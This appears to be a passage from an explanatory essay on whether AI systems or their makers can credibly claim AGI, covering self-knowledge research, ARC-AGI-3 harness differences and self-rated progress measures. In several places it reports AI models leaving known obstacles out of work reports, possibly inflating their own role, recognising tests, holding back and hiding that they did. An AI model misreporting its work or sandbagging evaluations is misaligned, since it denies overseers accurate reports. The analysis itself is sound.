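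The inductor avoids the earlier contradictions because neither its self-trust nor its self-knowledge is perfect. If it starts from ordinary arithmetic, it becomes increasingly confident that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, even if that length grows extremely fast. But its probability that no contradiction exists at any length never approaches 100%. It can also estimate its own probabilities accurately, but not exactly.

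This imprecision matters for sentences that defeat any forecast, as the "pass" or "fail" test did. One example is "today's probability for this sentence is below 50%", which is false if the inductor gives it a high probability and true if it gives it a low one. In a long series of such sentences, the inductor's probabilities settle very close to 50%, sometimes slightly above and sometimes slightly below. A trader that could predict which side of 50% each probability would fall on could make money, so the probabilities must vary in a way that no fast trader can exploit.

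The program needs too much computation to use in practice, but it is valuable as a proof that a reasoner can trust its future judgement to a reasonable degree without claiming to always be right. Its guarantees cover only mathematical sentences and facts about computations, so it would need other evidence to know how well it repairs software or translates letters.

### Truthfulness without breadth

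Truthfulness, as these theorems define it, is different from generality. Alexander's simplest example, a machine that lists nothing, is truthful because it never asserts a falsehood, but it has no abilities. Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful but may be unable to do anything except produce sentences about arithmetic and its own knowledge. Conversely, an agent that did nine tenths of an office's work could hold many false beliefs.

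The theorems also do not rule out an agent proving a claim about its own breadth. If it knew its code and had a formal description of its tasks, it might prove that it would complete at least 90% of them. Reinhardt's and Löb's theorems would prevent it from being certain that its proofs are never wrong, but it could prove the claim about its tasks without that certainty.

Allowing for some errors blocks Reinhardt's argument. Suppose a machine knows its own code and knows that nine tenths of its answers are right. Step 2 requires it to conclude that the sentence about program e is true because it knows that sentence. Its overall accuracy doesn't imply this, since that sentence could be among the other tenth.

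## What do a model's or its maker's statements add to a claim of AGI?

An agent could in principle prove a claim about its own breadth, but the AGI claims that people argue about rest on much weaker support, either a company's announcement that its model is an AGI or the model's own answer when a user asks. Both are testimony, and their value depends on what the speaker knows and on whether the statement would have been different if the claim were false.

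### Why a model answers as it does

When a user asks a chatbot whether it is an AGI, its answer draws on text about earlier systems, its training in how to describe itself, and any hidden instructions from the business that deploys it. The model will probably claim to be the first AGI, or deny being one, if those instructions tell it to.

The reply could still be true. To judge whether it is evidence, we can ask whether the model would have replied differently if it had lacked the ability. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system is general. A general system trained in this way would say "I am an AGI" 90% of the time, and one that was not general would say it 85% of the time. After hearing the claim, you should put the chance at

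(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.85) = 21%

The statement has changed your estimate by one percentage point. A denial is equally weak evidence if the developer trains every model to deny being an AGI.

Testers can check a model's claim about a specific ability by removing that ability and seeing whether the claim changes. If a model still says it can browse the web after an engineer disconnects its browser, its statement is no evidence that it has one. Testers can't remove generality as easily, but they could give a weak model and a strong one the same training in self-description. If both then claimed to be AGIs, neither claim would be evidence of generality.

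### What models know about what they are

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, built the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of more than 13,000 questions about a model's own nature and circumstances. Some test whether a model can recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from real use. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell well short of a human baseline on some tasks.

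Models trained as chat assistants did better on questions about themselves than the same models with only pre-training, although they did no better on tests of general knowledge. So post-training probably taught them some of what they knew about themselves. Training is a fine way for a model to learn facts such as its name, but its answers are then only as accurate as what it was taught.

Models can get even their own names wrong if their training doesn't clearly teach them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) examined 27 language models and found that about a quarter sometimes misidentified themselves. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT. A likely reason is that the web by then contained many pages of ChatGPT's output, in which it often answered "I am ChatGPT" when asked what it was. A model can learn a wrong view of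 its abilities in the same way.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found self-descriptions that do much better on this test. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which it always chose the riskier of two options, with no text describing the choices as risky. When asked about itself, the model described its attitude to risk as bold, while a version trained on cautious choices described itself as cautious. They also trained a model to write insecure code, again without labelling it as insecure, and the model reported that its code was less secure. The models gave different reports because they had learned different behaviour, and nobody had told them how to describe it.

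These models were reporting habits, though, and a habit can show in a record of choices. That record alone doesn't show whether someone is a good gambler, because that depends on whether the bets pay off. The models' reports were also incomplete. Some models could tell that their behaviour depended on a hidden trigger in the prompt, but they could not normally say what the trigger was.

Developers now test this kind of self-description before release. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misdescribe its capabilities and what its setup allows it to do. This is useful progress on questions that a tester can settle by looking at the tools, such as whether the model has opened a file or can send an email. Inspecting the tools would not show whether the model can do most office work.

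The models in the next version, GPT-6.2, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI acknowledges this in its system card, the document in which it reports its safety tests, as the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anyone who built a track record from such reports would overestimate the models.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

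OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman was slightly more cautious. He expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026). On 6 September, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

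None of them stated a range of tasks, a pass mark or a limit on resources. Press reports gave different definitions of AGI. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI defines it as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* described the usual definition as intelligence equal to that of humans. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could be smarter than most people and still need too much supervision to meet the charter's definition.

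When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes. No test result could disprove a claim of AGI in that sense. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar objection to Huang, saying he had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's statement sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it criticises independent experts for making the definition of AGI stricter whenever a model gets close to meeting it. Marcus helped develop a published definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. Settling the definition before a model arrives would address both complaints.

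We can test a maker's statement the same way as a model's, by asking whether the maker would have said the same about a model that was excellent but not general. Brockman was launching a product, and Huang sells the chips that such products run on, so both had reason to make the claim either way. Developers know things that outsiders don't, because they have run unpublished tests and watched their own staff use the model. But once they publish those results, calling the model "AGI" adds no further evidence.

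A company's statements are better evidence when they go against its interests. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company had little reason to publish that unless it was true.

### One model, two scores

The best-known evidence for the September claims was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. Players also score higher if they need fewer actions.

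ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it has written between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

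The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning time did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at its lowest reasoning setting, "none", but 62.7% with the Standard harness at its highest. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

Other models show similar gaps. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others below Astra's come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, which was presumably the adapter, since Faisal gives a lower score for the Standard harness.

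| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two models came out in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the other by two points with the developers' own features and trails it by eleven without them.

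The table also shows a problem with OpenAI's launch announcement, which compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra used the company's own harness, but the older model's score came from the official one. When both models use OpenAI's features, the improvement is about 62 points instead of 92, which is still a very large gain for two months.

### Does the harness count?

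Astra's 99.9% came from both the model and its harness, the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory feature and scored 38.3%, so most of the difference between the two scores must come from the newer model.

Another charge, in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize instead describes a change in how the model's memory works. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would forbid a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the developer reports them and their cost.

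Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected OpenAI of repeating its tests under slightly different conditions and publishing the best results. A draft of the announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which OpenAI later changed to 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's table, the first at Astra's maximum reasoning setting and the second at a lower one, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any setting. The six adapter scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, so choosing the best added about three points at most. Their suspicion may be better founded for other figures, such as Astra's published hallucination rate, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

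Whether to count the harness depends on what the claim is for. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do at work should include it, because the memory features come with the product. Those features also make the comparison with people fairer, since a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking on the previous move. The common harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

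ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. This requirement is demanding but defensible, because a model that can keep only its notes has to judge what it will need later, which is a kind of metacognitive control. But a person with severe memory loss might cope this way with a good notebook, though less well than before, and few people would conclude that she was no longer generally intelligent.

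The question "can you solve ARC-AGI-3?" has no single correct answer for Astra until someone specifies the harness, and engineers can change the harness after Astra answers. Laurente-Ticong reports a small experiment with real robot arms in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Astra stood bottles upright in 5 out of 10 attempts, then in 10 out of 10 after Robocurve gave it better control software.

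### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming that Astra is an AGI. It had said at the test's launch that beating the test would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance, whereas much real work has none of these features.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses its tests to look for tasks that people can learn and AI systems cannot. Under this definition, finding such a task counts strongly against a claim of AGI, but when an AI system learns the task, only that objection is removed. The foundation is preparing another test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, which is meant to test the invention of new ideas. Adding it doesn't change the standard for AGI, because the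 foundation didn't define AGI as passing ARC-AGI-3.

Astra's results on other tests were less impressive. In OpenAI's own table, it scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. According to Live Science, Astra also ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse on customer service and long documents. If Astra is AGI and its predecessor was not, the difference did not show up in the Intelligence Index.

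People disagree about the November models too. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and described it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, as "almost" AGI. He used a fairly narrow definition of AGI, an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Given a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also wrote an economics paper whose research design he thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

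Most of the failures he found were errors of judgement. The paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. The model had not properly preregistered its methods, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. When he asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard poetry course, the first version was accurate but not enjoyable. The model fixed such faults within minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not identified them itself.

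Mollick also asked the model to plan a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, and it put the chance of success at 20% to 40%. He stopped before launching the business, so the estimate remains untested. His tests were varied, but he chose them himself, so they can't be used to calculate what share of expert work the model can do.

In *AI #197*, thezvi was less enthusiastic about GPT-6.2 Astra, finding it intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and mostly kept using an older Claude model. Astra came first of nine models on Artificial Analysis's test with a simulated humanoid robot, completing 61 of 100 attempts, but none of the nine got any laundry into a washing machine. Whether that failure counts against generality again depends on the definition, since many definitions leave out physical work.

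### Companies that mark their own progress

Anthropic publishes a more specific measure than "AGI". Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models lead, with people supervising. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

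A lenient rater could inflate the figure considerably. Suppose the rater correctly identifies 90% of the work that Claude led, but also credits Claude with leading some work that people led. The table shows what share Claude would actually have led if such a rater reported 26%.

| Human-led work that the rater credits to Claude | True share that Claude led |
|---|---|
| 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 9% |

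The February index was under 1%. If the same rater had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work that month, the index would have been about 10% or higher, even if Claude had led nothing. So steady leniency cannot explain the rise, as long as Anthropic rated both months in the same way. But the rater could have become more lenient, or Claude's reports could have begun to make its part in the work look larger. Researchers could check this by having people rate a random sample from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

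In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had done so. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is much closer to a proper generality claim than Brockman's remarks, because it specifies the kind of task, the level and the supervision. But OpenAI set the target, chose the measurements and declared the result.

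The resources in such a claim include human help. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. But if all the tasks where people intervened would otherwise have failed, the success rate without help was less than half the rate with it.

Neither measure shows that the systems can judge themselves. Anthropic's rater reads evidence about work, as a human rater would, and it may share mistaken assumptions with the models it rates. Even an accurate figure would cover only AI research, a small part of what people usually mean by general intelligence.

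### Outside judges

An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it and Microsoft had one to dispute it. In their announcement, the companies did not specify which definition of AGI the panel would use, so its members would have had to settle on one before looking at any results.

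By the time Astra came out, Brockman could say that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract. This removed one motive for declaring AGI too early, which makes his statement about AGI slightly more credible. It also removed the main reason to call on a panel. Thezvi reports that OpenAI has since announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. They could see failures that the company would not otherwise publish, but checking how a model behaves is different from ruling on whether it is an AGI.

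Outsiders can test a model in ways that it cannot test itself from within a conversation. They can run it in two harnesses, as ARC Prize did, compare its answers with those of a weaker model that had the same training in self-description, or have experts mark its responses to a random sample of real requests. A system with enough access to copies of itself and to other people's records could arrange some of these tests too. It would then rely on the same evidence as the outsiders, and its privileged access would add little.

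Testing from outside is also difficult, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that held back in a test might have information about its ability that the testers lacked, but they could not rely on its answers if they asked, because it might also hide that it had held back.

Outsiders and the system itself can test its abilities on only a finite sample of tasks, and that sample cannot include kinds of work that nobody has thought of yet.
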